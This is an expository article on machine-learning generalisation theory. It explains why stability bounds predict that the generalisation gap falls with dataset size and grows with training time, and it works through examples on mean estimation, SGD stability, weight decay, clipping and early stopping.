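# Why generalisation error should fall with dataset size and rise with training time: stability bounds and where they fail

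## What is the overfitting argument, and what does it predict?

Overfitting is the tendency of a statistical model to fit accidents of its training data along with the underlying pattern. An overfitted model does better on its training examples than on new examples from the same source. The advice to prevent this by collecting more data and not training for too long is older than deep learning. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) gave the advice about training time a mathematical form. They proved that, for several kinds of model, the difference between performance on seen and unseen data has an upper bound that falls as the dataset grows and, in most cases, rises with the number of training steps. Their theorems are stability bounds, which limit how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced with another.

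### Losses, steps and epochs

A model here is a rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, written w. A loss function scores the model on a single example, and lower is better. The training loss (or empirical risk) is the average loss on the n training examples. The test loss (or population risk) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Researchers can't compute the test loss exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it on examples kept out of training and report the estimate as "test loss" or "validation loss".

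The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Rearranged, the definition gives an identity that the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as tautological but important:

test loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

Papers on stability usually call the gap between test and training loss "generalisation error", but other authors use that term for the test loss itself. Hardt and colleagues define the gap with the opposite sign, as training loss minus test loss.

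Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that for any fixed w, the generalisation gap averages zero over random datasets, because training examples and fresh examples come from the same distribution. This stops being true once w depends on the same sample used to compute the training loss.

Gradient descent chooses w by starting from some initial value and repeatedly moving it a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the training loss fastest. The step size η controls how far w moves. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from all n examples at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for neural networks, uses one randomly chosen example or a small batch, which takes far less computation per step. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. If T is the number of steps and K the number of epochs, then T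 = Kn when each step uses one example, and T = K in full-batch descent.

Whether more data makes overfitting start earlier or later can depend on whether training time is counted in epochs or steps. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed collections of web text. Training loss kept falling, while validation loss fell and then rose. Validation loss was lowest after about 14 epochs on 10 million tokens (word fragments) and after about 9 epochs on 100 million. With more data, the minimum therefore came earlier in epochs, but it came later in steps, at nearly 7,000 instead of roughly 1,100, because an epoch on the larger collection has ten times as many steps.

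### The two claims

The overfitting argument combines two claims. The dilution claim is that each of n examples contributes only 1/n of the training loss, so the peculiarities of any one example affect w less as n grows. The training-time claim is that each further step on the same sample lets the model fit more of that sample's peculiarities. Early steps mostly fit structure that many examples share, while later steps fit what remains, some of which is noise. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, in which training increasingly relies on narrow structure whose benefits carry over less well to held-out examples.

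The claim that generalisation error rises with training time, as practitioners usually understand it, depends on reusing the data. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, stress that if training uses each example only once, every step follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test loss, so overtraining cannot happen. Repeated passes let a model fit the idiosyncrasies of a fixed training set.

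Both claims are about the gap, and neither is directly about the test loss. By the identity above, the test loss goes on falling as long as the training loss falls faster than the gap grows. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, mark off the stages. At first both losses fall, the training loss faster, so the gap widens while the model is still improving. Then the test loss turns upward while the training loss keeps falling, and may approach zero. (A classifier can get every training label right and still lower its training loss, by growing more confident in those answers.)

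People use the word "overfitting" for either stage. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) defines it by test loss. A model overfits when it fits its sample so closely that some alternative with a higher training loss would have had a lower test loss. Many practitioners go by the gap instead, but they have no agreed threshold for how large it must be. Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, call it a judgement call. Among their students' misconceptions, they list the beliefs that a training loss of zero proves overfitting and that a difference of 0.5 between the losses does. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the best deep models often do far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only if it prevents a lower test error. This is surely the right priority for anyone who wants to use the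 model, but the stability theorems bound the gap. It is therefore safer to say "the gap grew" or "the test loss rose" than "the model overfitted".

### A worked example: estimating a mean

Both events occur in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The examples are numbers z₁, …, zₙ from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model is a single number w, a guess at the next value, and its loss on an example z is (w − z)²/2. The best guess is μ, but training uses only the sample mean z̄, which differs from μ by a random sampling error with variance σ²/n.

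The gradient of the training loss at w is w − z̄. A full-batch step therefore replaces w by w − η(w − z̄), which closes a fraction η of the remaining distance to the sample mean. After T steps a fraction (1 − η)^T of the distance remains. Starting from w = 0,

w = s·z̄, where s = 1 − (1 − η)^T.

With η between 0 and 1, s climbs from 0 towards 1, and training time enters the problem only through s. If someone now replaces one example z by another, z′, the trained w moves by s(z′ − z)/n. The 1/n is dilution and the s is training time. (Uniform stability, the quantity behind the general bounds, is a worst-case limit on how much such a swap can change the loss.)

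To find the gap, expand the squares. The test loss of w is half of w² − 2wμ + E[z²], and the training loss is half of w² − 2w·z̄ plus the average of the zᵢ². On subtraction the w² terms cancel, and the terms in z² agree on average. What remains is w(z̄ − μ), the guess multiplied by the sampling accident. Putting in w = s·z̄ and averaging over datasets gives s times the variance of z̄:

expected gap = sσ²/n.

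This is an exact value rather than a bound. It rises with every step, levels off at σ²/n, and falls in proportion to 1/n when T is fixed.

The test loss behaves differently. A fresh z scatters around μ with variance σ². The guess w has average value sμ, so it falls short of μ by (1 − s)μ, and it also varies from dataset to dataset with variance s²σ²/n. Together:

expected test loss = ½[σ² + (1 − s)²μ² + s²σ²/n].

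No amount of training removes the σ² term. The middle term is the part of the pattern the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks as s grows. The last is sampling noise the model has taken in, and it increases. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives (1 − s)μ² = sσ²/n, so the minimum lies at

s* = μ²/(μ² + σ²/n).

Engineers know this expression as the Wiener gain, the factor by which to shrink a noisy measurement. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) derives it as signal variance divided by signal variance plus noise variance. Here μ² plays the part of the signal and σ²/n the noise, so the best stopping time is the moment at which training has shrunk the sample mean by just the right amount. Solving for T,

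T* = ln(1 + nμ²/σ²) / ln(1/(1 − η)).

When μ = 1, σ² = 4 and η = 0.1, the best s for n = 10 is 0.714, which training reaches after about 12 steps. For n = 100, the best s is 0.962, which takes about 31 steps.

| Steps T | Gap, n = 10 | Test loss, n = 10 | Gap, n = 100 | Test loss, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.500 | 0 | 2.500 |
| 5 | 0.164 | 2.208 | 0.016 | 2.178 |
| 12 | 0.287 | 2.143 | 0.029 | 2.050 |
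| 31 | 0.385 | 2.186 | 0.038 | 2.019 |
| no limit | 0.400 | 2.200 | 0.040 | 2.020 |

With ten examples, test loss is lowest at step 12, when the generalisation gap has reached 72% of its final size. With a hundred examples, test loss is lowest at step 31, when the gap has reached 96%. This fraction always equals s*, so with more data the gap is closer to its maximum at the best time to stop. A large or growing gap is therefore a poor signal to stop training. Stopping at the best step also matters less with more data, since training forever instead raises test loss by 0.057 with ten examples but by less than 0.001 with a hundred.

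The rise in test loss also depends on μ and the training objective. If μ = 0, the starting guess is already right and every step raises the test loss. If μ is large compared with the noise, the rise is too small to notice. If the training objective includes a penalty on w² of the right strength, gradient descent with a small step size settles at exactly s*·z̄, so the test loss falls throughout training. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) likewise finds that stopping early brings no benefit in regression with many parameters under the optimal penalty of this kind, known as ridge regularisation.

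The linear networks that Advani and Saxe solved behave like the example. In each independent direction in the data, a signal term decays exponentially and a noise term grows to a limit. Their approximate best stopping time for a direction has the same logarithmic form as T*. Directions in which the data vary little are the slowest to learn and the most damaging once learned, so no single stopping time suits them all. Even so, in one of their examples, stopping at the best moment came within 3% of the error under the optimal ridge penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) proved a related guarantee in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, with no assumptions on the input features. In the limit of tiny steps, the error in the estimated parameters at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty strength 1/t. They trace early stopping back to 1989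 in neural networks and to 1974 in applied mathematics.

### Four properties of a loss

Exact solutions are rarely available outside least squares, so the theorems rely on general properties of the loss as a function of the parameters.

- A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters by a distance d changes it by at most L·d.
- It is β-smooth if moving the parameters by a distance d changes its gradient by at most β·d.
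- It is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, which rules out spurious local minima.
- It is γ-strongly convex if it also curves upward by at least γ in every direction.

The squared loss in the example has a second derivative of exactly 1 everywhere, so it is both 1-smooth and 1-strongly convex. It is Lipschitz only if w and z stay within a bounded range, because its slope grows with the distance between them. Strong convexity also makes the gap level off, and the bound that Hardt and colleagues prove for strongly convex losses does not depend on T either. Neural network losses are not even convex, so this argument does not guarantee that their gap levels off.

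### Predictions, and evidence that would tell against them

The argument predicts that the generalisation gap shrinks with a larger dataset if the number of steps is fixed, and widens as training continues on a fixed dataset, possibly up to a ceiling. A fair test of the dilution claim must hold steps fixed rather than epochs, because a larger dataset gets more steps in the same number of epochs. The argument also predicts that test loss will rise, but only if the noise the model absorbs comes to outweigh the pattern it is still learning. In the example, more data makes this rise start later and makes it shallower.

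If the generalisation gap did not shrink as the dataset grew, with training otherwise unchanged, that would count against the dilution claim. The training-time claim would be in doubt if the gap narrowed during repeated passes over the same data, or if it stayed flat from early on without having reached a ceiling. A training loss of zero would refute neither claim. Nor would a test loss that fell throughout training, though that would undercut the advice to train less.

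Such measurements cannot refute the theorems, because a bound only limits how large the gap can be, and it can rise with T while the gap stays the same. Experiments can refute the claim that the bound explains the gap. To support that claim, the gap must not only stay below the bound but also change with it as n and T vary, and the bound must be low enough to rule out some results that could have occurred.

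## Why does one example matter less in a larger dataset?

In the mean-estimation task, swapping one number moved the trained w by s(z′ − z)/n, and the expected gap was sσ²/n. Both contain the factor s/n because, for any learning algorithm, the expected generalisation gap equals the average effect of a certain kind of swap. If swaps barely change what an algorithm learns, its expected gap must therefore be small.

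### Two measures of a swap

Write S = (z₁, …, zₙ) for the training set and S′ for the same set with a fresh example z′ in place of zᵢ. Training on S gives w, and training on S′ gives w′. The loss of w on an example z is ℓ(w, z). An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

|ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ ε

for every training set, every replacement and every test example z, including ones that would almost never occur. (If training involves random choices, the losses are averages over those choices.) Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced this condition, although they removed an example instead of replacing it. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it changes the loss at most twice as much.

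On-average stability is less demanding because all the examples come from the actual distribution and only the loss on z′, the example that was swapped in, is measured. The form used in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) is the size of E[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)], averaged over the n positions i.

Worst-case and on-average stability can differ greatly. If the numbers in the mean problem all lie between −1 and 1, a swap changes the loss by at most 4s/n, while the on-average figure is exactly sσ²/n, with σ² at most 1. If the numbers are Gaussian, no finite ε exists, because the replacement could be arbitrarily large, but the on-average figure is still sσ²/n. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) argues that worst-case stability can be too restrictive because it covers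 every possible dataset, however unlikely. The advantage of worst-case stability is that one can prove it from the algorithm alone, without knowing the distribution.

### The replace-one identity

Consider the expected loss of w on zᵢ, one of its own training examples. Since zᵢ and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns S into S′, w into w′ and zᵢ into z′, so

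E ℓ(w, zᵢ) = E ℓ(w′, z′).

Averaged over i, the left side is the expected training loss. The expected test loss is E ℓ(w, z′), because z′ played no part in producing w. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected gap = average over i of E[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w′, z′)].

The first term in the bracket is the loss on an example when the model did not train on it, and the second is the loss on the same example when it did. The proof assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. It does not require the loss to be convex or the algorithm to minimise anything.

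If the algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, every bracketed term in the identity lies between −ε and ε, and so does the expected gap. On-average stability is the size of the expected gap written another way, so using it to explain the gap would be circular. The identity also doesn't show that one example matters less as n grows. It averages n terms, and showing that those terms are small takes a separate argument about the algorithm.

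### Where the 1/n comes from

Each example has weight 1/n in the training loss, so removing one changes that loss by only 1/n of a single example's loss. The minimiser barely moves if the training loss curves steeply around it, but it can move far if the loss is nearly flat there.

Regularisation supplies the curvature. Suppose the algorithm minimises

F(w) = training loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the parameter vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation requires that ℓ be convex and L-Lipschitz in w and that the algorithm find the exact minimum. The penalty then makes F strongly convex with constant λ, whatever the data.

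Let F₋ᵢ be F without the term ℓ(w, zᵢ)/n, let w₋ᵢ be its minimiser, and let d be the distance between w and w₋ᵢ. At distance d from its minimiser, a λ-strongly convex function exceeds its minimum by at least λd²/2. This holds for both functions:

F(w₋ᵢ) − F(w) ≥ λd²/2,

F₋ᵢ(w) − F₋ᵢ(w₋ᵢ) ≥ λd²/2.

Adding the two lines cancels everything that F and F₋ᵢ have in common, which leaves only the removed example:

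λd² ≤ [ℓ(w₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)]/n ≤ Ld/n.

So d ≤ L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most L²/(λn). Replacing an example at most doubles this:

ε ≤ 2L²/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved the result for kernel methods, a family that includes support vector machines. These models can have infinitely many parameters, but the bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The result does require an exact minimum, which SGD seldom reaches, so the bounds for SGD are derived by analysing its individual steps instead.

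For a numerical example, take L = 1, losses between 0 and 1, and parameters confined to a ball of radius 1. Feldman and Vondrák (2018) use the same setting for their examples in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

| Penalty λ | Bound on ε, n = 1,000 | Bound on ε, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 2 (vacuous) | 0.02 |
| 2/√n | 0.032 | 0.0032 |

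With λ fixed, a hundred times as much data divides the bound by a hundred. Making the penalty ten times weaker uses up the benefit of ten times as much data, and if λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bound does not fall at all. With no penalty the bound is infinite. Bousquet and Elisseeff concluded that their method offers no hope of good bounds for algorithms that simply minimise the training loss. (The mean problem escapes because the squared loss there is strongly convex without any help.)

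A large λ also pulls w away from values that fit the data. If the best w has length at most R, the penalty raises the expected test loss by at most λR²/2, and the gap adds ε to this. The sum λR²/2 + 2L²/(λn) is smallest at λ = 2L/(R√n), the last row of the table. The expected test loss is then within 2LR/√n of the best possible, and the bound on ε is LR/√n. With λ chosen this way, a hundred times as much data divides the bound by only ten. If λ is kept fixed instead, the bound falls at the full rate of 1/n, but the penalty keeps distorting the fit however much data there is.

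### From the average dataset to a single one

A bound on the expected gap describes an average over many datasets, but a practitioner has only one. If the gap were 0.3 on half of all datasets and −0.3 on the other half, its expectation would be zero. Some fluctuation is unavoidable even for a model fixed in advance, because its training loss is an average of n random numbers. With probability δ, it can differ from the test loss by roughly M√(log(1/δ)/n), where M is the largest possible loss. Someone who trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest training loss needs to know how often large gaps occur, because this selection favours models with large gaps.

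Bousquet and Elisseeff used McDiarmid's inequality. If a quantity depends on n independent inputs, and changing any single input moves it by at most c, then it exceeds its mean by c√(n ln(1/δ)/2) or more with probability at most δ. Swapping one training example moves the gap by at most 2ε + M/n. The test loss can change by ε, the loss on the unchanged training examples by another ε, and the swapped example adds up to M/n. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

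gap ≤ ε + (2ε + M/n)·√(n ln(1/δ)/2).

This works well when ε is about 1/n, because the second term then falls as 1/√n. When ε is about 1/√n, the factor √n cancels the decrease in ε. With ε = 1/√n, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 3.1 for a thousand examples and 3.0 for a hundred thousand. The gap cannot exceed 1, so neither bound is useful. This failure matters because the best penalty in the calculation above makes ε about 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrák point out that ε is also about 1/√n for gradient descent on smooth convex losses.

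McDiarmid's inequality is wasteful here because it allows for all n swaps to move the gap by the full amount. Feldman and Vondrák proved instead that, for losses between 0 and 1,

gap ≤ 8√((2ε + 1/n) ln(8/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof imagines running the algorithm on many independent datasets and picking out a run with nearly the largest gap. They do the picking by a randomised rule, borrowed from research on data privacy, that is itself stable. The expected gap of the chosen run is therefore still small, and if even the near-worst of many runs has a small gap, large gaps must be rare. For the regularised minimiser, √ε is of order 1/√(λn), a rate that Bousquet and Elisseeff had thought reasonable but could not prove.

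At ε = 1/√n this bound falls as n^(−1/4), but its constants are so large that, with δ = 0.01, it stays above 1 until n reaches roughly 730,000. The same paper's bound on the average squared gap, 16ε² + 2/n, is more useful at ordinary dataset sizes. Through Chebyshev's inequality, it limits the gap to about 0.13 for 100,000 examples, again with 99% probability. However, this limit grows quickly as δ shrinks, in proportion to 1/√δ.

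A year later, in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), Feldman and Vondrák found a much simpler route to √ε. They measured the gap on only n′ of the training examples. McDiarmid's inequality then contributes about ε√n′ and sampling noise about 1/√n′, and choosing n′ = 1/ε makes both about √ε. By repeating this step recursively and clamping extreme values, they reached a bound in which ε appears without a square root. The bound also includes some logarithms of n, one of them from the roughly log n levels of the recursion. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) removed one logarithm with a shorter proof that repeatedly splits the dataset into halves. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed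 the last log n.

| Source | High-probability bound on the gap, constants omitted | Size when ε = 1/√n and δ is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (ε√n + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | (√(εM) + M/√n)·√log(1/δ) | n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | ε·log n·log(n/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)²/√n |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | ε·log n·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | (log n)/√n |
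| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | ε·log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n) | 1/√n |

Bounds from 2019 onward imply that if ε is about 1/√n, a model's training loss estimates its test loss almost as accurately as if someone had fixed the model before seeing any data.

Apart from constants, the last row cannot be improved without further assumptions. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order ε + M/√n. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, then built a single learning problem in which the gap matches the last row at every confidence level, from ordinary ones to those where δ is exponentially small in n. That learner is far from typical because it uses a number of features exponential in n, but it shows that a sharper guarantee for a particular algorithm requires more information about it than ε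 and M.

### Why not bound the gap for every model at once?

Most classical theory uses uniform convergence instead of stability. It shows that, with enough data, the largest generalisation gap in a class of models is small, so it doesn't matter which model the algorithm chooses. Richer classes need more data. In ordinary classification, this approach covers every learnable class, because a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that this equivalence does not hold in general, using a convex problem that a stable algorithm can learn even though uniform convergence fails.

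The task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points when each observation reveals only some of a point's coordinates. The loss is the distance from the estimate w to the point, measured over the revealed coordinates, and w must lie within distance 1 of the origin. Suppose every point sits at the origin and a fair coin decides, separately for each coordinate, whether an observation reveals it. With n examples and 2ⁿ coordinates, the chance is at least 63% that some coordinate stays hidden in every training example. (For n = 20 this takes about a million coordinates.) If one does, a model that lies one unit from the origin along that coordinate has zero training loss, because no training example reveals the coordinate where it is wrong. A fresh example reveals that coordinate half the time, so the model's test loss is 1/2.

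In infinitely many dimensions such a model exists for every n, so the largest gap in the class never falls below 1/2. An algorithm that only minimises training loss may well return this model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also add a small term to the loss so that the training loss has a unique minimiser, whose test loss is at least 1/2 however large the sample.

The earlier derivation applies with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², because the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz and the dimension is irrelevant. The training loss does not depend on a hidden coordinate, so the penalty sets that coordinate to zero. The bad model is still in the class, with a gap of 1/2, but the algorithm does not return it. A stability bound can succeed here because it has to cover only what the algorithm returns.

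The penalty must do more than shrink the class to a smaller ball, because the same construction still produces a gap of r/2 for every n in a ball of radius r. One cannot choose r in advance, because the true centre may lie at the edge of the original ball. Stability can also give better bounds than uniform convergence in finite dimensions. Feldman and Vondrák note that, for several standard convex problems with d parameters, the best bound from uniform convergence is worse than the one from the stability of SGD by a factor of at least order √d.

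### When one example decides the output

The 1/n came from an algorithm that averages over its examples and has enough curvature to limit how far one example can move the result. Without these properties, a larger dataset may not reduce the effect of one example. For example, the 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that under this loss a deterministic classification algorithm has uniform stability of either 0 or 1. If swapping one example in some dataset of size n can change whether even a single prediction is correct, ε is 1 for that n. They avoid the problem by scoring the classifier's numerical output with a loss that changes gradually.

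An algorithm can also ignore most of its data. In the mean problem, it could return the first number, w = z₁. Replacing that number changes w by the full difference between the old and new values, so ε does not fall with n. The expected test loss is σ² for every n, about twice what the sample mean achieves on a large dataset. Yet the expected gap is only σ²/n, because the other n − 1 examples act as held-out data. The sample mean has the same expected gap. A gap that shrinks with n is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is learning from the extra examples.

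In the opposite failure, the gap never shrinks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a problem where each example is a number drawn from a continuous distribution between 0 and 1, and a model is a finite list of numbers. The loss is 0 for a number on the list and 1 for any other. A model that lists the whole training set has a training loss of 0. A new number is almost surely not on the list, so the test loss is 1 for every dataset size n.

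Nearest-neighbour classification, which is used in practice, can behave in much the same way. It gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Removing one example changes the prediction at a random fresh point with probability at most 1/n, so an example's influence on fresh points shrinks as the dataset grows. But the replace-one identity concerns the loss on the swapped example, where that example's own label decides the prediction. If no two examples coincide, the training error is zero and the gap equals the test error, which is one half for every n when the labels are coin flips.

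## Why does every training step add to the bound?

Hardt and colleagues bounded the stability of SGD without assuming that it reaches an exact minimum, by following the effect of a swapped example step by step. Their bound for convex losses grows with every step because each step has a 1 in n chance of using the swapped example, and convexity alone does not guarantee that later steps will undo the effect.

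### Two runs that differ in one example

We run SGD on S and S′, which differ only in their i-th example, from the same starting point and with the same step sizes. Both runs also use the same random sequence of positions, so at each step they use examples from the same position in their datasets. Let δₜ be the distance between the two parameter vectors after t steps, so δ₀ = 0. The runs can share their random choices because uniform stability compares losses averaged over those choices, and each run by itself is still ordinary SGD.

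With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both sets contain. Call the two current models v and w, and let g(v) and g(w) be the gradients of that example's loss at each. After the step, the squared distance between the models is

‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨g(v) − g(w), v − w⟩ + η²‖g(v) − g(w)‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the loss is convex and β-smooth, the inner product is at least ‖g(v) − g(w)‖²/β, a standard fact known as co-coercivity. The new squared distance is therefore at most

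‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g(v) − g(w)‖²,

which is no larger than the old one as long as η ≤ 2/β. In one dimension this is easy to picture. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so a gradient step moves the right-hand model further left than the other, or less far right. The distance can grow only if the step is so long that the models cross and overshoot.

The step uses the i-th example with probability 1/n, and the two runs then follow different gradients. An L-Lipschitz loss has gradients of norm at most L, so each model moves by at most ηL and the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL.

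Combining the two cases gives

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/n)·E δₜ + (1/n)·(E δₜ + 2ηL) = E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

Every step adds 2ηL/n to the bound on the expected distance. Summing over T steps, and multiplying by L to turn a distance between models into a difference in loss, gives the theorem:

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

The same bound holds if SGD shuffles the data and goes through it in the shuffled order, since it then uses the swapped example once per epoch. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the bound unchanged, so it does not depend on the number of steps alone.

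### Fixed steps or fixed epochs?

Suppose L = 1, η = 0.01, and SGD makes ten passes over 50,000 examples. It takes 500,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 5,000 and the bound is 2 × 5,000/50,000 = 0.2.

| Examples n | Steps T | Epochs K | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.2 |

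Doubling the dataset halves the bound if the number of steps, T, stays the same. If the number of epochs, K, stays the same, doubling the dataset also doubles T, so the bound doesn't change. With a constant step size, substituting T = Kn gives a bound of 2L²ηK, which doesn't depend on n. Over ten epochs, SGD uses each example about ten times, whether there are fifty thousand examples or a million, and each use can separate the two models by up to 2ηL.

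When the number of epochs K is fixed, as it usually is, this theorem's bound shrinks with more data only if the step size shrinks too. For example, step sizes of c/√t add up to about 2c√T over T steps, which makes the bound about 4cL²√(K/n), so doubling the data divides it by about 1.4. Larger batches do not restore the dependence on n. A batch of B examples is B times as likely to include the swapped one but gives it only 1/B of the weight, so each step still adds 2ηL/n to the distance. K epochs take 1/B as many steps, so the bound becomes 2L²ηK/B for a constant step size η. Raising η in proportion to B, as is common, cancels that reduction.

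The gap itself can still shrink as the dataset grows. In the mean-estimation problem, the expected gap is still exactly sσ²/n when SGD replaces full-batch descent, but s now depends on the number of SGD steps. After ten epochs on a large dataset, s is close to 1, so the gap falls as 1/n. The convex theorem doesn't capture this because it doesn't use the curvature of the squared loss.

### How curvature makes old differences fade

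If the loss is γ-strongly convex, a step on a shared example pulls the two models together. Their gradients differ by an amount that grows with the distance between them, and for η ≤ 1/β the step multiplies that distance by at most 1 − ηγ. The recursion becomes

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηγ)·E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

The distance can grow only until the shrinkage, ηγδ, balances the average push of 2ηL/n. This happens at δ = 2L/(γn), and multiplying by L gives

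ε ≤ 2L²/(γn).

Neither T nor η appears. Training for ever adds nothing to this bound, and it falls as 1/n at fixed epochs too.

A difference introduced k steps ago has shrunk to (1 − ηγ)ᵏ of its original size, so only about the last 1/(ηγ) steps matter. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, any difference halves in roughly 6,900 steps. For 50,000 examples and L = 1, the bound is 0.004, compared with the 0.2 that the convex theorem gives after ten epochs. The convex bound passes 0.004 after 10,000 steps, a fifth of an epoch. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) uses the same contraction to show that, for strongly convex losses, the privacy loss of SGD with added noise stops growing after a limited number of steps.

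The strongly convex result requires the parameters to stay within a bounded region, because the gradients of a strongly convex function grow without limit. Hardt and colleagues move the parameters back to the nearest point of the region whenever a step leaves it, which never increases the distance between two models. They also prove a bound that does not depend on T for step sizes that decay as 1/(γt). The early steps can be too large for the contraction argument to apply, but SGD is unlikely to have sampled the swapped example by then.

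The mean-estimation problem shows how loose the bound is. With numbers between −1 and 1, the squared loss has γ = 1 and L = 2, so the bound is 8/n. The true worst-case effect of a swap is 4s/n, and the expected gap is at most 1/n. The bound is too large partly because the proof allows the two gradients to have maximum length and point in opposite directions.

### Weight decay, clipping and averaging

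With weight decay, SGD multiplies the parameters by 1 − ημ at each step before subtracting the gradient. This is the same as adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so it makes any convex loss μ-strongly convex. The bound then stops growing with T and settles at 2L²/(μn). Hardt and colleagues include the penalty's gradient in L, which makes L larger. Altschuler and Talwar point out that this is unnecessary in their setting, because the penalty is the same for both datasets and its gradient cancels in the comparison. It cancels here too, so with L measured on the data alone, the bound for SGD at any point in training equals the one derived earlier for the exact minimiser. The penalty also worsens the fit to the data, as it does for the exact minimiser.

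Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C. Hardt and colleagues argue that this lowers the L in their bounds, but L appears in the convex theorem twice, once as the length of a push and once to convert distance into loss. Clipping limits only the push, so it could at most replace L² with LC.

Clipping may break the argument about shared examples, because it can drive two models apart on an example they share. Suppose the loss on that example is the convex function 50x² + y²/2, and the two models are at (0.1, 1.5) and (0, 1), which are 0.510 apart. An ordinary gradient step with η = 0.01 reduces the distance to 0.495. Clipping gradients to length C = 1 shortens the first model's gradient, (10, 1.5), to about a tenth of its length. The first model then barely moves in y while the second moves as before, and the distance grows to 0.516.

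A referee for ICML, which published the paper, doubted whether clipping preserves the paper's limits on how fast two models can separate. Altschuler and Talwar note that clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any convex loss, except in generalised linear models such as logistic regression. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a bound for clipped SGD without assuming convexity, but the bound limits the change in the gradient instead of the loss. It is also much weaker, because it multiplies the sum of the step sizes by √(T/n) instead of 1/n. With a fixed number of epochs and a constant step size, the bound grows with the dataset.

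Averaging the parameters over the whole run halves the bound. After t steps the expected distance is at most 2ηLt/n, and this limit averages about half its final value over the run. The bound for the averaged model is therefore ηTL²/n, or 0.1 in the ten-epoch example.

### When should training stop?

The easiest way to keep the bound small is to hardly train at all, which is no help to anyone who wants a low test loss. The missing quantity is the optimisation error, the expected amount by which the training loss exceeds the lowest training loss possible on that dataset. By definition,

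expected test loss ≤ expected lowest training loss + optimisation error + ε.

Averaged over datasets, the lowest training loss is never above the best achievable test loss. The model with the lowest test loss has an average training loss equal to its test loss, and on each dataset the lowest training loss is no higher than that model's training loss.

For the averaged model on a convex loss, a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin limits the optimisation error to

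D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. The first term falls as SGD covers that distance. The second comes from the randomness of single-example gradients and does not fall with T. Adding the stability term, ηTL²/n, gives a sum that falls and then rises with training time. For a fixed step size it is smallest at

T = (D/(ηL))·√(n/2).

With D = L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the best stopping point is about 15,800 steps, or a third of an epoch, where the sum is 0.011. After ten epochs the sum is 0.105, nearly all of it from the stability term. With a hundred times as much data, the best stopping point comes after ten times as many steps but a tenth as many epochs. It shifted in the same two directions for the language models that Yang and colleagues trained, although their losses are not convex.

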